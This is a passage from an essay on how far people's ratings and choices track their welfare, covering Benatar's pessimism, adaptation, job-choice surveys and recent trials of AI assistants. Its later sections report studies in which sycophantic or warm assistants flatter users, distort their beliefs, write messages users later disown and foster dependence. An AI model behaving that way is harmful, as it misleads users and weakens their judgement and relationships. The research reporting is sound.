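1. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future, and most of them think their lives are better than average. Psychologists call this the Pollyanna principle, after the heroine of a novel who finds something to be glad about in everything.
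2. People adapt to bad conditions, so their ratings recover even when the conditions do not.
3. People judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook the bad things that everyone has to put up with.
4. A favourable self-assessment is therefore poor evidence that a life is good.

In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar accepts that only the Pollyanna principle always raises people's ratings of their own lives. Adaptation and comparison can raise or lower them, but he thinks they act on people who are already too optimistic, so at most they reduce the optimism without removing it.

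Someone who rates their life surprisingly highly may be wrong about how well it is going, but a high rating can also arise without any error about welfare. Their life may have become better, perhaps partly because they see it in a good light. Or they may be using the scale differently, so that their 7 means something different from what it used to mean, or from what someone else's 7 means.

### Selective memory and optimism

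Margaret Matlin and David Stang, who wrote a book about the Pollyanna principle in 1978, reported that the share of experiences people see as pleasant hardly varies between groups, including children and mill workers. The philosopher Brooke Alan Trisel has pointed to studies that found less optimism outside Western cultures. Benatar replies that those studies tested only people's predictions, not their memories or their judgements of the present.

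Selective memory does cause errors when people judge how pleasant their past has been. Suppose someone has 60 good days and 40 bad ones, and remembers half of the good days but only a quarter of the bad. They will remember 30 good days and 10 bad ones, and think that 75% of their days were good. Someone with 40 good days and 60 bad ones, and the same bias, will remember 20 good days and 15 bad ones, and wrongly conclude that most of their days were good. The bias exaggerates how good the first person's life was and hides that the second person's was mostly bad, so we cannot tell which case we are in just by knowing that the bias exists.

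Thinking that one is happier than most people is a different kind of error, because it concerns rank. Even if everyone is happy, most people can't be happier than the median person.

Some of the positivity may be in the experiences themselves. Psychologists use the term "positivity offset" for people's tendency to feel mildly good when nothing in particular is happening. On a hedonist theory this makes life better, and people who report it are not mistaken. It could also explain why people give favourable ratings in very different circumstances. *Happy just because* reports how people in three Indigenous societies, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of the Congo Basin and the Punan of Borneo, answered a question about their satisfaction with life. *Happy just because* gives these shares of the answers:

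| | Very good | Good | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 9.6% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| Baka | 15.6% | 59.0% | 0.7% |
| Punan | 7.4% | 46.6% | 4.2% |

These are still people's own ratings, so Benatar could attribute them to the Pollyanna principle. Reports of how people feel at particular moments depend less on memory, and they are less cheerful. The philosopher Jason Marsh cites one study in which the average participant felt negative emotions more than a third of the time. He also cites a figure that 24% of people in the mostly rich OECD countries do not report more positive than negative experiences on an average day. About three quarters do, which suggests that a typical day is good on balance, but not as good as people's overall ratings imply.

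Benatar accepts that optimism improves people's lives to some extent, but he denies that it makes them as good as people think. This seems right on most theories of well-being, though it is harder to say how much people still overrate their lives.

### Adaptation to bad conditions

Suppose a woman rates her life at 7 out of 10 and then loses the use of her legs in an accident. Her rating drops to 4, but after a year it is back at 7. She may have stopped noticing what she lost, which would be an error. She may also have learned to get around, made new friends and found work she enjoys, so that much of the recovery is real. Or her standards may have changed. In an example Marsh takes from the philosopher Dan Haybron, someone who rates their life 6 out of 7 falls seriously ill and is worse off, but becomes more satisfied because the illness has changed their outlook, which makes it unclear what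 a 6 means.

*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation involves many processes, including shifts of attention, changed background assumptions, coping strategies and support from other people. Coping and support can make a life better, whereas a change in background assumptions may change only how a person rates it. So when people's ratings recover after a loss, we need to know how they recovered to tell whether the ratings are wrong. The answer also depends on the theory of welfare. On an objective-list theory that counts physical abilities, someone who has lost such an ability may still be worse off even if she feels just as happy as before.

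Landau (2021) points out in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* that adaptation is often incomplete. Many people never fully return to their earlier level of happiness after a major change. Benatar replies that some adaptation is enough to make self-assessments unreliable, but Landau objects that this shows only that self-assessments are imperfect. People also adapt to good things, such as winning the lottery, and may then underrate what they have.

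### Comparison with other people

Living to 100 seems like doing well mainly because most people die sooner. In his essay *No life is good*, Benatar lists other things people tend to overlook, such as how much time they spend tired, hungry, bored, or too hot or cold.

This premise seems to be mostly about how people use the scale. Someone who rates their life 8 out of 10 may mean that it is going well for a human life, which can be true even if all human lives are bad. They are mistaken only if they conclude that their life is good by some absolute standard. Comparison with other people can also change welfare itself, since envy is unpleasant and pride is pleasant.

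Benatar thinks the absolute standard is the one that matters. He imagines a species, *Homo infortunatus*, whose members suffer more than most humans and dismiss complaints about their lives by saying that a much better life would not be a life of their species. We would not find that convincing, so he thinks we should not excuse our own lives in that way either. Trisel calls Benatar's standard arbitrary. Benatar answers that perfection is the only standard that isn't arbitrary, because any lower one needs a reason for stopping there.

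In reply, Landau points out that distance from the best imaginable case is a bad measure of whether someone has enough. The investor Warren Buffett, for example, owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, so he is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything, but he is not poor.

Landau also finds a tension between adaptation and comparison. If lottery winners compare themselves with others, they should be more satisfied for as long as they stay richer, but adaptation is supposed to return them to their earlier level of satisfaction. The tension is serious only if both effects are complete. Partial effects can coexist, but each then distorts people's ratings less.

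### Whether overrating shows that lives are bad

Benatar accepts in *No life is good* that people could overrate lives that are in fact good. To argue that lives are bad, he relies on separate claims, for example that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good, and that people spend little of their lives with their desires satisfied. Landau replies that even if each unit of bad counts for more than a unit of good, a life with much good and very little bad is still good overall.

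The philosopher Saul Smilansky defends people's ratings of their own lives by pointing out that people report more happiness in countries where we would expect it. Benatar answers that we would see the same pattern if people everywhere rated their lives too high but started from different conditions. His reply is sound, but it also limits his own argument, because if ratings still rise and fall with conditions, they remain useful for comparing lives even when they are too high.

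Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, asks whether people would notice if their lives were bad. A belief tracks the truth in this sense only if the person would give it up if it were false. Marsh gives several reasons to doubt that people's beliefs about their own lives pass this test. Evolution would have favoured creatures that valued their lives, whether or not those lives were good. People, including some atheists, also tend to feel that misfortunes happen for a reason. One American who was held prisoner in Vietnam for eight years, and who endured torture and three years of solitary confinement, later said that he would not remove the experience from his life if he could.

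But Marsh denies that this supports Benatar's conclusion. If we lived in a computer simulation like the one in *The Matrix*, we would still believe that we didn't. Our belief that we don't live in a simulation therefore fails the test, but that is no evidence that we do. Marsh also shows how easy it is to describe the same life in opposite ways. Billions of people want to be richer, cleverer and better looking and never are, but billions also want to talk to their friends, eat a good meal and listen to music, and they do so all the time.

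Marsh thinks we should take seriously the possibility that many lives are either too hard to assess or thoroughly mixed, in which case neither optimism nor pessimism about them would be justified. But a biased report can still be evidence, so lives may be easier to assess than this suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all lives are good, and that 90% of people with good lives and 60% of people with bad lives call their lives good. Hearing someone call their life good then raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 60%. If only 20% of people with bad lives call them good, the chance rises to 82%.

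Landau in effect argues that we are closer to the second case. The psychologists whose work Benatar cites describe people's illusions about themselves as mild, and Landau infers that if someone calls their life excellent, it is probably at least good. But most of this research is about how people overestimate things like their skills or their control over events, and someone who is only mildly wrong about those could still be badly wrong about their life as a whole.

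Landau adds that the research concerns only how people judge themselves, so we could still trust our judgements of other people's lives. That helps with matters an outsider can check, such as health or knowledge, but less with how a life feels, because outsiders mostly rely on what the person tells them about that.

Another difficulty for Benatar is that he thinks some lives are worth continuing. In *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?*, Sušnik (2020) argues that if people are so deceived about the quality of their lives, they may be equally deceived in thinking them worth continuing. Benatar himself says we should expect many people to want to go on living when it is no longer worthwhile. But if some lives really are worth continuing, it is unclear why he calls them very bad. Sušnik compares this to telling a student who has passed that their work was very bad. Benatar would say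 that a film can be bad enough to regret going to see but not bad enough to walk out of. He still needs a further argument that lives worth continuing are bad rather than merely imperfect.

### When to believe what people say about their lives

In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) partly defends people's testimony about their own well-being. When disabled people say they are happy, a common response is that they have merely adapted. Marsh points out that everyone adapts by the same psychological processes, so anyone who dismisses disabled people's reports on this ground should also doubt their own. They could consistently trust both or doubt both.

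Marsh trusts people more when they describe their own lives than when they compare them with lives they haven't lived. A woman who has been deaf from birth is in a much better position than a stranger to say that she is happy and values being deaf. She has less basis for saying that she would have been no happier with hearing, because she has never lived that life. Similarly, Marsh feels sure that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota, but admits that he probably doesn't know.

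Choices between lives are nearly always of this second kind. At most one of the two lives is the respondent's own, so even someone who can report perfectly on their own life may be guessing about the other.

### How stable the ratings are

Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argued that people more or less make up their self-assessments on the spot, drawing on whatever comes to mind. If so, these assessments would be of little use. When interviewers asked students about their life satisfaction and then about how often they went on dates, the answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. When the question about dating came first, the correlation was 0.66. In another study, asking about marriage first raised its correlation with life satisfaction from 0.32 to 0.67. Finding a dime could also make people report being more satisfied with their whole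 lives. Schwarz and Strack put the usual correlation between people's answers on two occasions at only about 0.40.

They also found that small changes in presentation could reverse the effect. When the interviewer introduced the questions about marriage and life satisfaction together, the correlation fell to 0.18. People had just answered the question about marriage, so they apparently took the general question to mean "apart from your marriage, how is life?" The drop reflects a different interpretation of the question rather than an error about their lives.

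An effect of question order would be a serious problem for a reward function fitted to such answers. Everyone who gets the same questionnaire sees the same order, so the effect would not average out like ordinary noise. But later researchers mostly failed to find effects this large. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack writes on his blog, Replication Index, that only a few studies by Schwarz and Strack show strong effects, and that other researchers found much weaker ones, often indistinguishable from chance. Schimmack is a party to this dispute, because he co-wrote the review that the blog cites.

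The answers are also more stable than Schwarz and Strack suggested. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an analysis of four large national surveys by Richard Lucas and Brent Donnellan, who estimated the reliability of single questions about life satisfaction at 0.72 on average. This means, roughly, that 72% of the variation in answers reflected differences in how satisfied people were, and the rest was noise. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, 4,999 people answered the same five questions twice, six years apart. Their two scores had a correlation of 0.66, even though many of their lives must have changed. The average score was 27.0 both times, on a scale from 5 to 35 where 20 is neutral. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* concludes that passing thoughts cannot explain this much stability.

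This is good evidence that people do not invent their answers. It does not count against Benatar, though, because someone who always rates their life two points too high will also give very stable answers.

### Would people skip parts of their lives?

Another approach is to ask people which parts of their lives they would rather not experience. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill reports an unpublished study in which people said they would skip about 40% of their waking time. This seems to suggest that much of ordinary life is not worth living through.

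But people can want to skip an hour that is good. Someone on a train to see a friend might happily skip a mildly pleasant journey, because they could then start the visit at once and would enjoy it more. The same goes for work, if people imagine that it will still get done.

People may also be thinking about the average quality of their day instead of the total. Suppose someone is awake for 16 hours, with 9.6 hours worth 6 each and 6.4 hours worth 1 each. Skipping the hours worth 1, which are 40% of the waking day, raises the average from 4 to 6 but lowers the total from 64 to 57.6. If what matters is pleasant experience, and nothing replaces the skipped hours, this person has made their day worse. Rating a wonderful life lower because it ends with some mildly pleasant years would be the same mistake, if it is a mistake.

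Even if every skipped hour were bad, the day could still be good. With the skipped hours at −2 instead of 1, the day's total would be 44.8. Conversely, someone might refuse to skip a miserable night at a dying parent's bedside, because being there matters more to them than how it feels.

The question is still useful because it compares an hour of life with no experience at all, which comparisons between two lives of equal length never do. A better version would make clear that skipping the hour shortens the person's life by an hour, and that whatever they would have achieved in that hour will not happen. Until someone publishes a study using such a version, the 40% figure is weak evidence that people overrate their lives.

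### Which errors cancel

Even if Benatar is right that everyone overrates their life, a fitted ranking could stay the same. Suppose one life is worth 5 and another 6, but people overrate both by 2 points, as 7 and 8. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which is still 1, so with β = 1 it predicts that 73% of people will choose the better life, with or without the error.

If people overrate bad lives more than good ones, as they might if they adapt to hardship, only part of the error cancels when two lives are compared. They might judge a life worth 2 to be a 5 but correctly judge a life worth 8. A reward function fitted to their choices would still rank the two lives correctly, but it would put the difference between them at 3 instead of 6, so a system using it would underestimate the benefit of helping someone out of the worse life.

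An error that favours familiar lives can reverse the ranking. Suppose life Q is better than life P by 1, but everyone adds 2 to whichever of them resembles their own. People who live like P will choose Q only 27% of the time, and people who live like Q will choose it 95% of the time. The result then depends on who takes part:

| Share of respondents living like P | Share of answers favouring Q | Fitted difference (Q minus P) |
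|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 41% | −0.38 |

If equal numbers of respondents live like P and like Q, their biases partly offset each other and the model still ranks Q first, though by a smaller margin than it should. Once more than about two thirds of respondents live like P, the model ranks P first, and collecting more answers from the same mix of people will not correct the error.

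If people overrate every year by the same amount, the error also favours the longer of two lives, because it works like a constant added to each year's reward.

The same thing happens when the alternative is not to exist, whether because a life ends or because it never begins. Non-existence contains nothing for people to remember selectively or adapt to, so its score stays at zero while the score of living goes up. If a year is really worth −1 to the person living it but seems worth 1, 73% of people will choose to live it, when only 27% would if they judged it correctly. The fitted reward for that year will be positive when it should be negative. More comparisons between lives of equal length would not reveal the mistake.

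## When choices and ratings part from welfare

A biased answer looks like an accurate one, so researchers need something to compare it with to find the bias. Economists have asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. Researchers can also compare how much people like an AI assistant with how those people are doing weeks later.

### Choosing the less happy option

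In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people to imagine choosing between two jobs. One pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on work nights. The other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows about 6 hours of sleep. People said which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life as a whole.

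The researchers wrote 13 such scenarios and surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The table gives some results for people who answered both questions, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option / second option | Who answered | Answers agree | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
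|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep / more income | Patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep / more income | National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep / more income | Students | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Being near friends / more income | Patients | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Sociable college / selective college | Students | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following an interest / practical career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
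| Apple / orange | Students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

If people had treated the two questions as the same and made random slips, reversals in the two directions would have been about equally common. That is what happened with the fruit, which was included as a check on the method. But nearly everyone who gave conflicting answers about the two jobs chose the one that paid more, though they expected to be happier in the one that allowed more sleep. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people chose the option with more money than expected to be happier with it.

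Students' choices and their predictions of happiness agreed least often on the kinds of decision they had listed as important in their own lives. In the career scenario, 62% of students thought that following their interest would make them happier, but 70% would choose the practical career. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices would put the practical career ahead by 0.85 in log-odds, while one fitted to the predictions of happiness would put the interesting career ahead by 0.49.

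Asking the same person both questions may exaggerate the gap, because it draws attention to the contrast. In scenarios tested both ways, the gap averaged 10.8 percentage points when people answered both questions and 7.4 when each person answered only one. However, any single pair of options misses some people who would give up happiness for something else if the trade-off were different. Some patients chose between an easier life with a good income and a life of sacrifice that would leave a legacy, at three levels of income. About 12% gave conflicting answers at any one level, but 22% did so at one level or more.

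To find out what else people wanted, the researchers asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life, such as health, romance and social life. After accounting for predicted happiness, four of these stood out in explaining the students' choices. For each of the four, the table shows how much the strength of a student's choice (on a six-point scale) rose with each extra point in the aspect's rating (on a seven-point scale).

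| Aspect of life | Change in choice per point |
|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.46 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.12 |
| Control over one's life | 0.08 |
| Family's happiness | 0.08 |
| Social status | 0.06 |

Happiness was easily the best single predictor of choices. It explained 38% of the variation by itself, and adding all the other aspects raised this only to 41%. In the career scenario, however, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%. The exact weight of each aspect is less certain, since aspects near the top of the questionnaire tended to get larger weights.

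A pilot question came closer to a choice between lives. Students said whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990, and which birth year they thought would make them happier. Most picked 1990 both times. Of those whose answers differed, more than half preferred 1990 but expected to be happier if born in 1950.

### Error, or more than happiness?

Some psychologists regard such reversals as mistakes. Christopher Hsee and colleagues suggest that people making a decision give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. On this view, people who choose the tiring job know they would be happier in the other one but fail to act on that knowledge.

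The other reading is that people want more than happiness, and knowingly give some of it up for their family or for a sense of purpose. The students' explanations mostly fit this, as many mentioned the happiness of family and friends, or long-term success. When the researchers asked the students about any conflicting answers they might have given, only 7% called them a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret them. The 7% figure is some evidence against error, but people often don't realise they are making a mistake.

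Weak willpower does not seem to be the main explanation either. In 28% of cases, what people expected to choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose, but the other aspects of life still mattered when the researchers analysed what people would want to choose. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues also doubt that social pressure explains the results, because it would probably favour the less well-paid option. That seems right for sleep and friendship but less so for careers. In the career scenario, the family's happiness was the strongest predictor of choice after the student's own, so some students may have been choosing what their parents wanted.

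Whichever interpretation is right, the two questions can produce opposite rankings, and a designer can't detect this from a dataset that contains only choices.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Both questions in these surveys asked for predictions, so people could also be wrong about what would make them happy. Suppose someone expects the better-paid job to make them happier and would choose it, but after six months of short nights they are less happy than they would have been in the other job. Their two answers agree, even though both favour the job that makes them less happy. The 83% agreement therefore shows that people mostly choose what they expect to make them happy, but not that their predictions are right. Mistaken predictions also can't explain the reversals, because people who gave conflicting answers chose the option they themselves expected to make them less happy.

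People probably misjudge their choices partly because they imagine how a new situation will feel at first and forget that they will get used to it. A pay rise or a warm new acquaintance then looks better in advance than it turns out to be. To detect this error, researchers must measure how people feel at the start and again later, as several recent trials of AI assistants have done.

The most detailed of these is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download, by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, talked about its supposed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, which the person talked to for 5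 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more so. The participants made no predictions themselves, but a developer who trains a model on first impressions in effect predicts that they will last. Here, that would have overstated warmth's later advantage nearly threefold.

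Kirk and colleagues also measured well-being before and after the month, using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. These are the average differences between the warm and cold versions:

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
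| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

People liked the warm versions more and wanted more of them, but using them had little or no effect on their emotional health. The 95% range for the effect ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another), so the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small benefits or harms.

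Some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. About 23% became sadder about conversations ending but found the AI less likeable and engaging. This resembles, in milder form, Parfit's imaginary drug, which creates a strong daily desire for something that gives no pleasure. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

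The topic of conversation also mattered. The researchers had some participants discuss personal and emotional matters and others discuss UK policy debates. At first, those who discussed emotional matters found the AI 3.9 points more likeable than the policy group did, but after a month their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse. Here the topic with higher early ratings had the worse later outcome, although the effect is tiny and may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm. After a month, the policy group had better emotional health than people in a separate study who had only one conversation, while those who discussed emotional matters had about the same emotional health as those people.

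### Other trials of AI assistants

Following an assistant's advice is a stronger sign of approval than a high rating. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of conversations with GPT-4o involving 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with it for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. For serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, the figure was 60%, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Two weeks later, the advice had not improved their well-being. Good career advice might take longer than that to help, so the trial is better evidence that people trust the advice than that the advice is useless.

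*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of assistants that tend to agree with users and affirm what they do. The studies had 3,075 participants in total, and one lasted three weeks. When people could choose between styles of reply, a majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. But after three weeks with a sycophantic assistant, people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, and almost as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

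Lower satisfaction with friends could mean that the friendships had become worse, or only that an always patient assistant had raised people's standards. Either change would leave people worse off according to most theories of welfare, but they would have lost something besides contentment only if the friendships had become worse.

Researchers can also test whether people benefit from something they choose to use by taking it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with American ChatGPT users, some of whom gave up AI assistants while a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. Those who gave them up became less lonely and spent more time with other people. They had all been using ChatGPT by choice, so the result is evidence about real choices as well as stated ones. But loneliness is only one part of welfare, and someone might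 reasonably accept a little more of it for an assistant that saves hours of work.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with artificial characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with people. This evidence is weaker because the study did not assign users at random, so their lives may have been getting worse for other reasons, and because only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

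AI can also help a little. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, students who received an AI programme meant to support their mental health became less lonely than the control group and felt a stronger sense of belonging, but the standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04. The trials therefore suggest that liking an assistant is weak evidence of whether it improves people's lives, though they do not show that liking it is a sign of harm.

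Using an assistant can also change what people prefer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. This was true even when they had not chosen the AI themselves, in which case its support was no better. Kirk and colleagues also found that using a warm version for a month increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

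This complicates using comparisons as evidence of welfare. Suppose 40% of people would choose an AI over a friend before using the AI, and 55% would afterwards (the numbers are invented). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the earlier answers would put the AI 0.4 behind the friend, and one fitted to the later answers would put it 0.2 ahead, even if the AI had not improved.

### Ratings of disempowering conversations

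Trials can follow only a few thousand people, but companies have ratings from very large numbers of real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used such data from Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
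- their actions do not fit their values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is worthless scrub, their values by pressuring them into putting jobs before nature when that isn't what they really think, or their actions by writing a public comment for them that misstates their position.

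A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which the assistant confirmed a user's delusions, judged who was right in a relationship, or wrote every message the user sent to a partner. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

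Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of some kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%, compared with under 1% of those about software.

To see whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

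The pattern changed when there were signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. These latter users often expressed regret, for instance after sending a message that Claude had written and feeling that "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly went on believing in it. Users seem to give a conversation a lower rating when they notice that it has harmed them, and those who have been successfully deceived don't notice.

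These comparisons are limited because users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same message. People looking for agreement may simply give a thumbs-up more readily.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

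Another 804 people read about a conflict in which an online community had judged one person to be in the wrong, and answered as if they were that person. The effects were larger, at 62% and 28%. This second experiment is better evidence that flattery misleads people, because in the first nobody knew who was at fault. Neither experiment measured people's relationships or well-being later.

### What a preference model favours

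Companies usually train an assistant using a preference model, which is a reward function for replies, rather than directly on thumbs up. They can choose training data for this model that also reward honesty and avoiding harm. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such replies, generated 32 replies to each prompt, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest.

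Choosing replies by the scores of a preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless produced disempowering replies about as often as picking at random. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it also means that training on the model's scores would not reliably remove such replies. The prompts were artificial, and the program that labelled replies as disempowering was sometimes inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

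The paper mentions another possible explanation for the high ratings, "a robust human desire to defer". Many people are glad to have someone else decide, and the paper accepts that deferring can be reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. If users have a settled wish to hand over some decisions, their ratings may reflect what they really want. Some users' regret over messages written by Claude is evidence against this explanation in their case, but we cannot tell from the data how many others were content.

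### The argument about single-session labels

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, attribute much of the problem to when companies collect feedback. The usual labels, which people give during a single session, are cheap and plentiful, but regret, dependence or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear and are hard to trace to a particular reply. Training therefore reinforces whatever pleases people immediately, and tests that use the same kind of label will not reveal the harm.

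One example is a person who keeps asking whether someone is interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. But hearing it every few days for two months can keep the person from facing the obvious conclusion that the other isn't interested, even though each reply would be preferred to a blunter one. The harm comes from the whole series of replies, so no label on a single reply can record it.

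The paper proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, partly with feedback given in hindsight. Users could choose an assistant that does what they ask, thinks with them or challenges them. Critics may call this paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that users could always overrule the assistant or leave the mode, though they admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Critics may also say that follow-up surveys are noisy and intrusive. They reply that companies already train on proxies such as engagement, and nobody checks how these affect people's lives in the long run.

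The argument about what single labels leave out is convincing, but people can still think beyond the short term in a short session. In the delivery-van experiment by Knox and colleagues, people gave a clip's end point almost as much weight as what happened during the clip. Someone comparing two pieces of advice can also consider where each would lead. Their labels will mislead if they get this wrong, or if a reply pleases them so much that they don't consider it. The neutral preference model is some evidence that careful choice of data can offset some of the pull towards flattery, although Kirk and colleagues found that people overrate warmth on first impression even when nobody is deceiving them.

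Waiting longer before asking would not remove every bias either, because after a few months people may have adapted to a bad decision or lowered their standards to fit it. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring progress with established questionnaires, including one on satisfaction with life. An assistant that encouraged people to expect less would then earn a good score.

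## What makes a choice a mistake, and whether choices can show it

Some people choose a job they expect to make them less happy, and others grow fond of a chatbot that does nothing for their well-being. In both cases, their stated preferences conflict with another measure of welfare, but the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. To call a choice a mistake, we need a standard for what the person should have chosen. The three main candidates are what the person would choose if well informed, what they choose in conditions that don't mislead them, and what makes their life feel better.

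### Informed preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences, which people express in their choices and statements, from informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. An actual preference is mistaken if it conflicts with the informed one.

In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which doesn't work against his type of the disease. He would ask for medicine A if he knew the medical facts, so his informed preference is for A. Informed preference is attractive as a standard mainly because a doctor who gives Ron medicine A corrects him by his own aims, without imposing anyone else's idea of a good life.

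The standard can also handle some cases of weak will. A drug addict may decide after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, yet still give in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi thinks his real preference is to stop, especially if he shows he is serious by seeking medical help. A dying patient, however, may decide just as carefully to keep taking addictive painkillers. Harsanyi also excludes preferences that are not really the person's own, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone affects because it is fashionable.

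Nobody can observe an informed preference, and Harsanyi accepts that it is a theoretical construct. Benjamin and colleagues came fairly close to measuring one when they asked students what they would want themselves to choose. But being asked that question gives students no new information, so their answers can reveal weak will but not ignorance of what a career or an illness is like.

Learning what a life is like can also change what a person wants. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who might come to love salad and despise meat. Harsanyi resolves such cases by using the person's present informed preferences, but it isn't obvious why the present self should decide for the later one.

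### Choices in conditions that do not mislead

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by the choices people actually make rather than by hypothetical ones. Roughly, option x is better for someone than option y if they never choose y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this ranking contains no cycles, and no other standard that always respects people's choices ranks more options.

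Suppose we ask someone about Life A, with 60 very good years, and Life B, which adds five mildly pleasant ones. She picks A when she compares the two lives side by side. But when we ask whether she would want the five extra years after the first 60, she says yes, which amounts to picking B. Bernheim and Rangel's standard then ranks neither life above the other.

They say that the standard "lends itself to principled refinements". An obvious refinement is to set aside choices people make in misleading conditions, such as when they are in a hurry or have misread the description. If we had good reason to think that reading about whole lives makes people fixate on endings, we could ignore her first answer and rank B higher. This requires only a judgement about when people choose badly, not a theory of what is good for them.

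However, we can't learn from choices which conditions are misleading. If she picked A under every description because she always gives too much weight to endings, A would still count as better for her under the standard. The word "never" is also too strict when answers are noisy. Someone who picks the better life 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of doing so 500 times in a row, so a designer would have to use "rarely" instead.

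### How life feels

If welfare is the quality of experience, a choice is a mistake when it leads to a less pleasant life. *Preferences as fairness judgments* attributes this account of welfare to Jeremy Bentham, whose hedonism was the basis of neoclassical economics in the 19th century. One modern measure, the U-index, is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. Researchers can ask people about their experiences as they happen, which they cannot do with informed preferences. Experiences also provide a standard for judging a person's choices even when those choices conflict.

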